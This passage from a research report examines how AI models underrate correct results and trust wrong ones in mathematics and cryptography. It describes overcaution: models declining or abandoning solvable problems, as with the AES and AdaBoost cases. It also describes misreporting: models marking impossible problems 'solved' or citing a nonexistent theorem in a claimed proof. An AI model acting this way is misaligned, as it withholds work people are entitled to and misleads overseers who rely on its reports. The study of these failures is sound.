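But peers may not be independent, and Kelly says that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." Goldman's example of the guru's followers illustrates the same point. Kelly cites G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford almost all accepted a distinction about meaning that those trained at Harvard mostly rejected. Many of them evidently held their view because their teachers did. Copies of a model are even less independent, because they all had exactly the same training.

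A second copy can still catch random slips, and Christensen's discussion of two people, Alice and Ben, helps to explain why. Alice's belief can serve as a check on Ben's reasoning, because she may avoid a mistake that he makes. It can't serve as a check on her own. A second copy is like Alice in relation to slips that vary from run to run, and like Ben consulting himself in relation to errors that come from training. (The earlier calculation with shared errors shows how quickly the second kind limits the value of agreement.)

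How much a copy can help therefore depends on the source of the doubt. If a model has a flaw from training, every copy shares it, so none can check the reasoning as the unaffected friend could. If the problem arose in one conversation, for example because a user pressed the model toward a conclusion or an early mistake shaped everything after it, a fresh copy that hasn't seen the conversation is much closer to that friend.

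Disagreement between copies is more informative than agreement. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch may both read four degrees too high, so their agreement shows little. But if one reads 68 degrees and the other 72, at least one must be wrong. Similarly, if one copy accepts a proof and another rejects it, one of them has made a mistake that their shared training did not force on both. Neither copy's verdict deserves more weight, so on the equal weight view each has a 50% chance of being right. The copies can usually do better than that by finding the first step on which they differ and having someone check it by other means.

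## Cases of AI systems discounting correct results

An AI system can miss a correct result by declining to look for it, by abandoning the right idea partway through, or by rejecting a finished result that someone else supplies. Developers' accounts of real research contain examples of all three, but rarely show what the same system would have done under different instructions. Controlled experiments make that comparison, though mostly on questions with known answers.

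### Declining to try

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. One version, AES-128, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers also attack versions with fewer rounds, partly to estimate how secure the full cipher is. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers built software that let the model Claude Mythos Preview propose ideas and test them by experiment. The researcher then asked the model for a better attack than any known one.

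Claude at first declined to try to improve on the best attack on seven-round AES, calling improvement impossible. After early runs found nothing, it wrote that there was nothing easy to find because AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence." That is a good reason to expect the full cipher to resist attack, but it has much less bearing on the seven-round version, where the best attack was the latest in a long series of improvements.

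The researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible, and that they need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions to tell them to look for new ideas, and found some that helped against six rounds. The researcher asked why it wasn't attacking seven rounds, and afterward sent only three messages of substance. When Claude kept searching for simple attacks, the researcher said that the goal was new ones and that the model was as good as a top researcher. When Claude proposed switching to another cipher, the researcher refused. The last message asked for hard findings instead of easy ones, and none of the messages contained any cryptography.

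Claude had the central idea within about a week. The best existing attack uses a large precomputed table, and at one stage the attacker has to try all 256 possible values of an unknown quantity. Claude devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker doesn't need to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, and other savings only partly make up for that, but the new attack is still 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the time. It remains impractical because it needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

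Erik Wang's *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) reports similar refusals in mathematics. AdaBoost is a learning algorithm that repeatedly reweights its training examples. Three researchers asked in 2012 whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle. Claude Opus 4.6 regularly refused to work on the question because it recognized the problem as open, and every model in the project did this at some point. GPT-5.4 Pro showed that the weights do not always cycle by producing a counterexample, which now needs only 2,500 training examples.

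OpenAI seems to have expected the same behavior when it set its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to work on the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is about networks in which removing any one connection never cuts any part off from another. It is that each such network has a collection of loops that together use every connection exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces use every edge twice, because each edge borders two faces. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* instructs the model to assume that a complete proof exists and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. It also forbids the model to search the web just to find out whether the problem is open, or to answer by saying that it is open or explaining why it is difficult.

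Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt OpenAI published is meant to get the model to put in the effort the problem needs. According to the magazine, many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid a problem by pointing to failed human attempts. But OpenAI published only one successful prompt, without trials that tested each instruction's effect, so readers can't tell which parts mattered.

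The best comparison so far comes from Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*. They gave seven AI agents 40 mathematics problems that people or AI systems first solved in 2026, with three hours per problem and no web access. A solution counted only if two independent programs accepted its Lean proof. In one arm, the agent could stop at any time. In the other, whenever the agent stopped, software resumed the session and told it how much time remained, until the agent submitted an acceptable proof, ran out of time or stalled.

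| Agent | Solved when the agent chose when to stop | Solved when software resumed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 |

The three agents that gained most, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models, were also the quickest to quit. Without intervention, they typically ended an attempt within about four minutes, and sometimes within seconds. Some of the gain may come from memory, because OpenAI's systems had produced many of the original solutions. After Yao and colleagues excluded problems that a model's own family had solved or that it could have met in training, GPT-6.1-sol's score rose from 2 to 4 out of 15 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0 to 3 out of 30. Each agent made one attempt per problem in each arm, so differences of one or two problems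 may be luck. Still, GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had been giving up on problems they could solve.

An AI system is sometimes right to stop without claiming a result. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026), a model tried to prove an open statement, failed, and reported that its reasoning was incomplete. The expert who assessed it approved of this restraint. Claude's first response to the AES task looks similar because it also claimed no result, but the graph theory model had made an attempt. An overseer who sees only "no solution found" can't tell the two cases apart without asking what the system tried and for how long.

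### Dropping the right idea

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. Its designers entered it in a competition for signatures that would withstand quantum computers, run by NIST, the US standards agency. It had survived two years of expert review. Its security rests on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it in an attack, but they had not determined whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently.

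Two instances of Claude Mythos Preview looked into this idea together. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages they agreed that they had an attack. According to Anthropic, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break. Anthropic also published working code for the attack, which makes this claim far easier to check than the one about AES.

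The two instances had the same training, so training alone can't explain why one rejected the idea. That instance may have misjudged how much computation the idea needed, an error that a second instance can catch. If each instance has an even chance of wrongly discarding a workable idea, and their errors are independent, four instances will all discard it only one time in sixteen. A single-agent system would have recorded the idea as a dead end, and later agents reading its notes might never have returned to it.

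A model can also abandon a correct answer when it reviews its own work. *MatSciBench* (2025) asked five models to review and revise their own solutions to materials science problems. The revisions spoiled 342 answers and improved 233, lowering overall accuracy by 2.1%. The most common reason a correct answer became wrong, in 69.6% of cases, was that the model found a fault that wasn't there. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by 2.6%, compared with 1.1% on hard ones. This makes sense because when most answers are already right, a review can spoil more of them and has fewer real errors to fix.

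These five models answered without a long written reasoning stage, so current systems may do better. The experiment also gave them nothing to check their answers against. A failed substitution or a proof step that Lean rejects points to a specific error. If a model reviews its own answer and concludes only that something seems wrong, it has just added another opinion from the same source.

### Giving way to a user

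A user who objects without giving a reason supplies little evidence, yet many models change their answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts, by asking models questions with and without a user's opinion about the answer. A wrong opinion reduced accuracy at every level of difficulty, and a right one raised it. When the wrong opinion was phrased in the most damaging way, models correctly answered only 5% of the hardest questions and 57% of the easiest. Models are therefore especially easy to mislead when they are least sure, as they are likely to be about an unexpected research result.

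A model can validate a user's challenge without changing its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models validated the user in 85% of their replies to a challenge but kept their original claim in 65%, so an opening such as "you're right to question this" is a poor guide to whether the model has dropped its claim. The 65% figure doesn't measure reliability, because a model should keep its claim only when the claim is right.

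Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that the same models can be both too reluctant and too ready to change their answers. They measured a model's confidence when it had no memory of its first answer, which is impossible with people. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer merely because they had chosen it, which made them less likely to change it. But they also gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. Bayes' rule justifies neither tendency, since equally reliable advice should count as much against an answer as for it.

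Models in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) often failed to correct false statements in a user's message, even though they could identify the same statements as false when asked to verify them. They objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. This would be reasonable for a fact the model can't check, since textbooks are usually more reliable. But if the model has worked out that the statement is false, the attribution shouldn't affect whether it speaks up.

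### Rejecting a result from someone else

Soon after Levent Alpöge announced his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the blogger Max Woolf, writing as minimaxir (2026), sent it to 14 models without web search access. The message began, "Help, I think I found a counter example to the Jacobian conjecture," and gave the formula, the determinant of −2, and the three points that the map sends to the same place, which was all the information a model needed to check the counterexample.

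Seven models confirmed the counterexample, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max. Five rejected it: GLM 5.2, Mercury 2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, North Mini Code and Laguna XS 2.1. MiniMax M3 reached its length limit without answering, and Claude Opus 4.8 asked for more information.

All five rejections rested on the claim that the determinant varies from point to point. Asking for a point where the determinant isn't −2 is an easy test of that claim, because anyone can calculate the determinant at a given point. At (1, 1, 0), for instance, the nine slopes form the rows (13, 41, 8), (30, 52, 12) and (−4, −3, −1), and the determinant is −208 − 738 + 944 = −2. It has the same value at every other point.

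These models may have made algebra mistakes without giving any weight to expert opinion. Woolf read their displayed reasoning and saw no sign that they doubted a random person could have found a counterexample. But a model that expects a mistake may stop checking its own expansion once it seems to find one. Results from a second prompt give slight evidence about the cause. In that prompt, Woolf wrote that a cat had jumped on the keyboard and produced the formula, and left out the words "Jacobian conjecture." Nemotron 3 Ultra still rejected the determinant, but GLM 5.2 initially doubted and then accepted that it was −2 everywhere, and Mercury 2 called the claims consistent.

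The test has only one published answer per model for each prompt, so the change may have nothing to do with the missing words. A model's answers vary from run to run, and GLM 5.2 might have accepted the original message on a second try. Woolf also used default settings, which can limit how long a model reasons, and included several small models. The most serious limitation is that every message contained a correct counterexample, so a model that agrees with everything would have scored as well as one that did the algebra. A fairer test would mix in copies of the map with one coefficient changed, run each version many times, and give half the models the determinant problem without mentioning the conjecture.

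### Learned beliefs and evidence in the prompt

Despite these five rejections, most experiments find that when what a model learned in training conflicts with what a user shows it, the model follows what the user shows it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models received a single document that contradicted something they had learned, and four of the five models followed the document in at least 94% of cases. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested two models on questions they could answer correctly on their own. Given a misleading passage, a Qwen model answered correctly only 8.2% of the time and a Llama model 12.0%, although both were allowed to use their own knowledge.

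Newer and larger models are sometimes more likely to keep their learned answers when a document contradicts them. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models did this most often among those tested, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models, which anyone can download. Models were least likely to accept a document that made an obviously counterfactual claim. A message that a famous conjecture has been resolved may look like such a claim to a model whose training ended before the news. Models mentioned the conflict between the document and what they had learned in only about a third of replies, so users often couldn't tell that the model had chosen between two answers.

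Sticking to a learned belief is often the better choice. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), three open-weight models did not retreat from the scientific consensus when users expressed skepticism about climate change, vaccines or evolution but offered no new evidence. A good judge should hold firm in that situation and still accept Alpöge's map after checking it. These experiments mostly measure whether models trust a document that asserts something. They don't show whether a model will trust a calculation over its memory when it can do the calculation itself.

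### Possible causes

One proposed explanation is that models learn from text that describes hard problems as hopeless. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that training on published papers turns a field's consensus into the model's prior and biases the model against ideas that depart from it. One example in the paper is Dan Shechtman's 1982 observation of a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which an established theorem ruled out for periodic crystals. The theorem was correct, but it did not apply to Shechtman's material, which was not periodic. Claude made a similar mistake with AES when it treated the strength of the full cipher as a reason not to attack a version with only seven rounds.

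*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) offers a more direct test. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in 60 models that tracks how difficult people find a problem. They then altered this activity in one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while it solved competition problems. Shifting it toward "easier" raised accuracy and shortened the answers, and shifting it toward "harder" did the opposite. This is good evidence that perceived difficulty can cause failure, though the model is small and the problems all had known solutions.

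Outdated beliefs about AI may also lead a model to discount its correct results, since much of its training text describes weaker systems. The AES researcher evidently had this in mind when telling Claude it was as good as a top researcher. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about its own ability can change its behavior. They trained open-weight models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who felt either incapable or capable.

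When models could answer factual questions with "I don't know", the "incapable" versions did so about three to six times as often on questions that both versions could answer. Without that option, the two versions scored almost equally. The "incapable" versions were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong. A belief stated in the prompt usually had the same effects as one instilled by training, which suggests that a sentence of encouragement could matter too. Wu and colleagues also found that training on any of the negative beliefs, including being unlovable, made models give up on hard problems more often, so on that measure a generally negative self-image may matter as much as doubts about ability. The experiment shows that a poor self-image can make a model withhold answers it could give. That Claude refused the AES task for this reason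 is only a guess.

Outdated beliefs about the subject are easier to document, as with Claude's denial of the Jacobian counterexample in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*. Correcting such a belief can lead to new results. In *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), a user told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might have a small counterexample. The model found one in four variables without further help, and Claude Fable 5 then reduced it to three. But the news was also a mathematical clue, because the Gaussian moments conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture and therefore had to be false too.

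Developers also train models to admit uncertainty and avoid inventing results, which could make them too cautious. A direct test would compare the same model before and after that training. The nearest substitute is an experiment that varied the instructions models received. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) used nine pairs of engineering problems, each with a sound version and a flawed one that had no consistent solution. Some models were warned to check the problem first and told they could report it as flawed.

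With the warning, Claude Opus 5 rejected all nine flawed problems, up from three, and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected eight, up from none. But five models also began to reject sound problems, up to three of the nine. Opus 5 went from two to nine pairs in which it both solved the sound version and rejected the flawed one, while GPT-5.5 fell from seven to four. Because the same warning helped one model catch flawed problems and made another reject sound ones, a developer can't choose how strongly to warn a model without testing it for both kinds of error.

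### What encouragement does

The encouragement in the AES messages and the cycle double cover prompt may correct a false belief that the problem is hopeless, or it may simply lead the model to make more attempts. More attempts can help a lot even if the model's beliefs don't change. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, 64 independent attempts have a 47% chance of at least one success.

The results from Yao and colleagues at least partly support the second reading. Their software stated only the remaining time, without offering praise or claiming that a solution existed, and this raised GPT-6.1-sol from two solutions to seven. But time did not help everywhere. Most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's resumed attempts stalled with hours left, with the agent repeating that it could make no further progress.

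Redirecting a model may help more than urging it to try harder. Wang told the models to keep pushing for a complete solution to the AdaBoost question, but they made no real progress. The breakthrough came after Claude Opus 4.6, in a fresh conversation, proposed a specific way to build a counterexample, and Wang told GPT-5.4 Pro to pursue the disproof. The AES messages also steered the search by ruling out easy attacks and other ciphers. The apparent encouragement in these cases was partly direction about what to work on.

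The experiment on perceived difficulty provides some evidence for a true bias. When the researchers made problems seem easier to the small Qwen model, it became more accurate while writing less, so extra effort can't explain the improvement. Testing whether the same is true of research problems would require giving two groups of agents the same budget and telling only one group that success is likely. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a comparison for its result.

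Encouragement may also increase the number of false claims. OpenAI told its model to assume, correctly, that the cycle double cover conjecture was true. A similar prompt for the Jacobian conjecture would have had up to 64 agents searching for a proof that does not exist. OpenAI's prompt also gives conflicting instructions about failure. One passage allows the model to report its strongest partial result if no proof survives, but later passages require it to return only with a complete proof. A model that follows the later passages and finds no proof has no permitted way to stop, which puts pressure on it to accept a flawed argument.

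OpenAI countered this by assigning some agents to attack every candidate proof, looking for particular mistakes such as loops that use a connection more than once or arguments that assume an equivalent form of the conjecture. The prompt also kept most agents from learning which approach was currently favored, so that they wouldn't all adopt the same attractive error. These precautions matter because models produce bad proofs of open problems. In Wang's project, Gemini Deep Think often claimed solutions whose flaws it could detect immediately when asked.

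A hypothetical example shows how caution can make a system miss correct results. Suppose a cautious system works on 1,000 open problems and claims 22 proofs, of which 2 are correct. When encouraged, it claims 207, of which 7 are correct. If a check passes every correct proof and 1% of false ones, about 91% of the proofs that pass are correct without encouragement, compared with 78% with it. Encouragement therefore yields five more correct proofs for a modest loss of reliability. With a weak check that passes 20% of false proofs, the shares fall to 33% and 15%, and encouragement raises the number of false proofs that pass from 4 to about 40.

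The scores in *OpenFrontiers* can't show how large this effect is in practice, because its Lean checkers discard false proofs before anyone counts them. A developer can limit the risk by encouraging only the agents that search for proofs. An agent that checks a proof should not be told that a proof must exist, since that gives it a reason to overlook a faulty step.

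## Cases of AI systems trusting wrong results

AI systems also make the opposite mistake of trusting wrong results. They predict successes that don't happen, accept flawed arguments, and report unsolved problems as solved. These errors arise at different stages of the work, and a system that makes one may avoid the others.

### Forecasts that were six times too high

Khaitan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, half of them obscure and half moderately well known. It chose 100 and, before trying to settle them, estimated its chance of success on each. The team later excluded 13: eight that already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three that posed no clear true-or-false question, and the two conjectures whose statements lacked a condition. For the other 87, the average forecast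 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine (10.3%).

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the model solved the problem and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 after a success and 0.64 after a failure. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time or the roughly 0.09 by answering 10% every time.

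A second measure, AUROC, depends only on how the forecasts rank the problems. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.714, so it ranked the solved problem higher in about 71% of such pairs.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
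|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0 |

A mathematician could have used this ranking to decide where to spend time. Of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, four were solved (24%), compared with 7% of the rest. But an 80% forecast was much too high to take literally.

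The main limitation is that the model chose the problems. Selection can produce overconfidence even in a forecaster who is right on average. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on each of 1,000 problems, but estimates 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, so its average estimate is exactly right. If it lists only the problems it rated at 50% or more, every forecast on the list is 20 points too high. Some of the gap that Khaitan and colleagues found may have arisen this way, so their figures don't show how the model would do on problems that someone else picked, though they are more relevant to a system that picks its own.

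The evidence for the ranking is also thin. There were only nine successes, and several came from closely related problems. Allowing for those links gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of roughly 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. The team didn't report how much effort the model spent on each problem, so it may have succeeded more often on problems with high forecasts partly because it spent more effort on them. Only one success came from the better-known half of the list, and the model had given that problem 50%, the lowest forecast allowed.

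The model's reports of what it had done were much more accurate than its predictions of what it would do. It claimed only partial progress on 75 of the 100 problems. However, another instance of the model screened every claimed solution, and Khaitan and colleagues don't report how many it rejected.

### Reductions that look like progress

The only 90% forecast was for a problem about the shape of a surface. The model reduced the problem to a set of inequalities but could not prove them. Khaitan and colleagues repeatedly saw the model treat a plausible reduction as nearly a proof.

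A reduction replaces one problem with another whose solution would settle the first. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Gowers writes that ChatGPT 5.6 Pro often ends a response to an open problem with an acknowledgement that it hasn't answered the question and a claim that it has reduced the problem to a smaller, better-defined one. Gowers finds this encouraging at first, but much less so by the fifth time, when there is still no obvious progress.

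One reason for caution is that a new statement that implies the original can't be more likely to be true than the original, and may be false even if the original is true. If a true conjecture goes through five reductions, each with an 80% chance of turning a true statement into another true one, the final statement has only about a 33% chance of being true. A narrower question can also be just as hard as the one it replaced.

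Gowers suspects that models lack a "nose" for whether an approach is making progress. They learn mostly from finished proofs, which leave out failed attempts, and they work so fast that they have less need to abandon a bad approach early. He presents this as an impression from his own conversations and expects models to improve.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen recent papers and gave it to OpenAI models in up to three rounds. In the second and third rounds, the models worked only on unresolved conjectures and started from the earlier attempts. A typical unresolved attempt contained between five and eight intermediate results with proofs, and read as if a solution was close. But neither the length of an attempt nor the number of results in it predicted whether the next round would succeed. In one third-round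 response, the model reported that the central inequality in the previous attempt was false.

Some of the partial progress was useful. Of the 11 proofs the models proposed in the third round, seven built on earlier attempts and four took a different approach. An overseer can't tell from the amount of partial work whether it is useful.

### How many claimed proofs fail

The failure rate depends heavily on what happens to a proof before experts see it. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. At least two expert referees graded each of the 39 submissions. Seventeen passed with at most minor revisions. Of the other 22 (56%), three needed major revisions and the editors rejected 19.

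The rejection rate is higher than the rate of false claims, because at least four of the rejected submissions were openly presented as incomplete. In one that was not, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro derived the solution almost immediately from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. In another, the same model claimed a complete proof but misquoted a published result, treating something that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. The model had called this the key point in its submission.

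The referees often found that a submission proved the routine steps in careful detail but skipped over the hardest one. Checking a random sample of steps would therefore make such a proof look better than it is.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro fell short on five of the ten problems, and the editors' summaries don't report that it flagged a gap in any of those five. OpenAI had supplied the prompt, which told the model not to return without a complete proof, as did the prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture. The organizers didn't test another prompt, so the effect of this instruction is unknown.

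Screening can considerably lower the share of accepted results that are wrong. *QED* (2026) describes a system whose AI verifier accepted only 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts then accepted all 17. With only 17 accepted proofs, a true failure rate as high as 16% would still be consistent with the result. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one model writes a proof and a second instance criticizes it. They sent its work on open problems to the researchers who had posed them and received 21 reviews. Five solutions were complete, two were promising but not fully verified, and 12 outputs made partial progress or none. The other two correctly solved easier problems than the researchers had meant. No reviewer found that an output claiming to solve the stated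 problem was mathematically false. The critic is unlikely to catch a misreading because it tends to read the problem the same way as the instance that wrote the proof.

Results that a company announces have usually gone through even more selection. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten results from August 2026 and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result that had survived scrutiny. That record is weak evidence of how reliable a model's first answer is when someone asks it to prove a conjecture.

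The rates also change quickly. ProofCouncil passed on six problems in the June test. In the project's third batch, in October 2026, ProofCouncil got nine of ten problems right and GPT-6 Astra got seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). MerLean got four and Humanize got none. The problems were new, so the batches aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of system clearly matters.

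A review by the same model can't replace a review by experts. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, the models claimed to have settled 125 of the 200 conjectures, and 84% of those claims passed a review by a new instance of the model that made them. No expert checked the claims, and the team warns readers not to treat either number as a rate of solved problems.

### Known solutions announced as new

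A correct result may not be new. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open," according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Thomas Bloom's website had listed them, and "open" there meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them, and Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation," as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports.

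The model had done a useful literature search, but people presented its findings as discoveries. Checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake, because an old proof is as valid as a new one. Testing whether a result is new requires a search for earlier work.

By May 2026, models were far more capable. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) recalls that people could at first laugh off the Erdős "solutions" because many were already in the literature. He then reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical help from him.

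AI systems still make mistakes about novelty. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's list of 100 open conjectures included five for which others had already published solutions. In the June test by Abouzaid and colleagues, two submissions on a problem about Möbius bands followed a published proof so closely that they reused its labels, but neither cited it. The referees accepted the mathematics but objected to the missing credit.

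### A flawed proof that every model first accepted

AI systems can also trust other people's wrong results. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested models on four published economics papers, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. The best known is the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations. One of its propositions is that, under certain conditions, an economy can't be in equilibrium without a bubble. In the proof, Tirole shows that one quantity shrinks to zero and infers that the interest rate must settle at a particular level. But the interest rate could instead rise without limit while the economy's capital disappears.

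Toda asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT and a paid reviewing service called Refine about the proposition. None initially found the error. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro came closest. It called the result and its core logic correct but said the printed proof was not fully rigorous. When Toda asked why the interest rate had to settle, it identified the gap, and after several more prompts it constructed a counterexample with a complete proof. Gemini defended the argument through several rounds of objections and conceded the error only after Toda uploaded the published correction.

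ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did better on a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota. The paper's proof assumed that if a sequence of numbers doesn't converge, it must keep having steps larger than some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t), for t = 1, 2, 3, …, is a counterexample. It keeps swinging between −1 and 1, but more and more slowly, so its steps shrink toward zero. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the error when Toda simply asked it to check the proof. It gave a similar counterexample and then proved the original proposition correctly.

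Toda's overall conclusion is that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. That conclusion fits Tirole's paper better than Kocherlakota's. But a correction to Kocherlakota's proof had been in print since 2023, so the model may have learned of the error in training. The correction to Tirole's paper came out only in May 2026, and Toda turned off web search and memory for the ChatGPT Pro test.

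Toda's objections were all right, so a model that simply agreed with them would also have reached the right answer, as in Max Woolf's test of the Jacobian counterexample. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's reversal on Tirole's paper carries more weight than Gemini's because it led to a counterexample that others can check and that differs from the published one.

### Impossible problems reported as solved

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems in its main test, each pair containing a sound and a flawed version, without warning them about the flaws. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The sound version gives a gauge reading that agrees, while the flawed version gives a downward movement of 2.84 mm. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved"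 or "cannot solve."

Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, gave 90 replies to flawed problems and failed to reject the problem in 12. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 of them the model answered a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as solved. In the beam problem, the model usually ignored the gauge and calculated how far the end would lift. An engineer who read the whole reply would see this, but software that read only the status would record a solved problem. In five of the 11 cases, the correction appeared only in the text outside the structured answer.

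Claude Sonnet 5 often ran a check that exposed the flaw, then drew the wrong conclusion from the check. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the false gauge reading and based its answer on it. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems.

The researchers later retested four Claude models, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. They did not tell the models to check for flaws.

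| Model | Flawed problems rejected with "cannot solve" | Flawed problems rejected with "flawed" | Sound problems solved with "cannot solve" | Sound problems solved with "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

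Opus 5 improved on both flawed and sound problems, so probably much of its trouble was in how it reported flaws. The other three models rejected more flawed problems but solved fewer sound ones.

These figures varied between runs with the same prompts. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the retest about a day later. Eight of the 12 original failures involved the beam with the gauge, where ignoring one bad reading is a natural way to fix the problem.

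Something similar happened with the conjectures that Jenne and colleagues collected. Some of the models' counterexamples were trivial objects, such as a graph with a single point, that the conjectures' authors had probably meant to exclude. The models sometimes noted in their responses that the counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and suggested a corrected version. The first-round prompt included an instruction to follow the authors' intended meaning, but the only verdicts it allowed were proof, counterexample and unresolved, with none for a misstated conjecture.

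### How a system can be both too timid and too confident

The same model can give up on problems it could solve and also claim too much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically abandoned the research problems in *OpenFrontiers* within minutes, yet it twice failed to reject an impossible mechanics problem. Predicting whether it will solve a problem, judging a finished argument and reporting that argument's status are different abilities, and a model can be too pessimistic in one and too confident in another.

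A model makes a forecast before it has any argument to examine. Whether the forecast is too high or too low may depend on the problem's reputation. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts were too optimistic for a list that left out the most famous problems, whereas Claude's was too pessimistic for AES, which it knew as a heavily studied cipher. Testing this would require forecasts from one model on both kinds of problem. Forecasts that are too high are fairly easy to correct once a model has a track record. Dividing all 87 of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts by six would have reduced its Brier score from 0.351 to about 0.09, but it would not have changed their ranking or made any proof more reliable.

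Errors in judging a finished argument are harder to correct. In the June test, Schmitt and colleagues found that ProofCouncil's critic accepted a wrong solution to one problem and kept rejecting a solution to another that the referees considered correct up to minor revisions. Making the critic stricter or more lenient could have fixed at most one of these errors.

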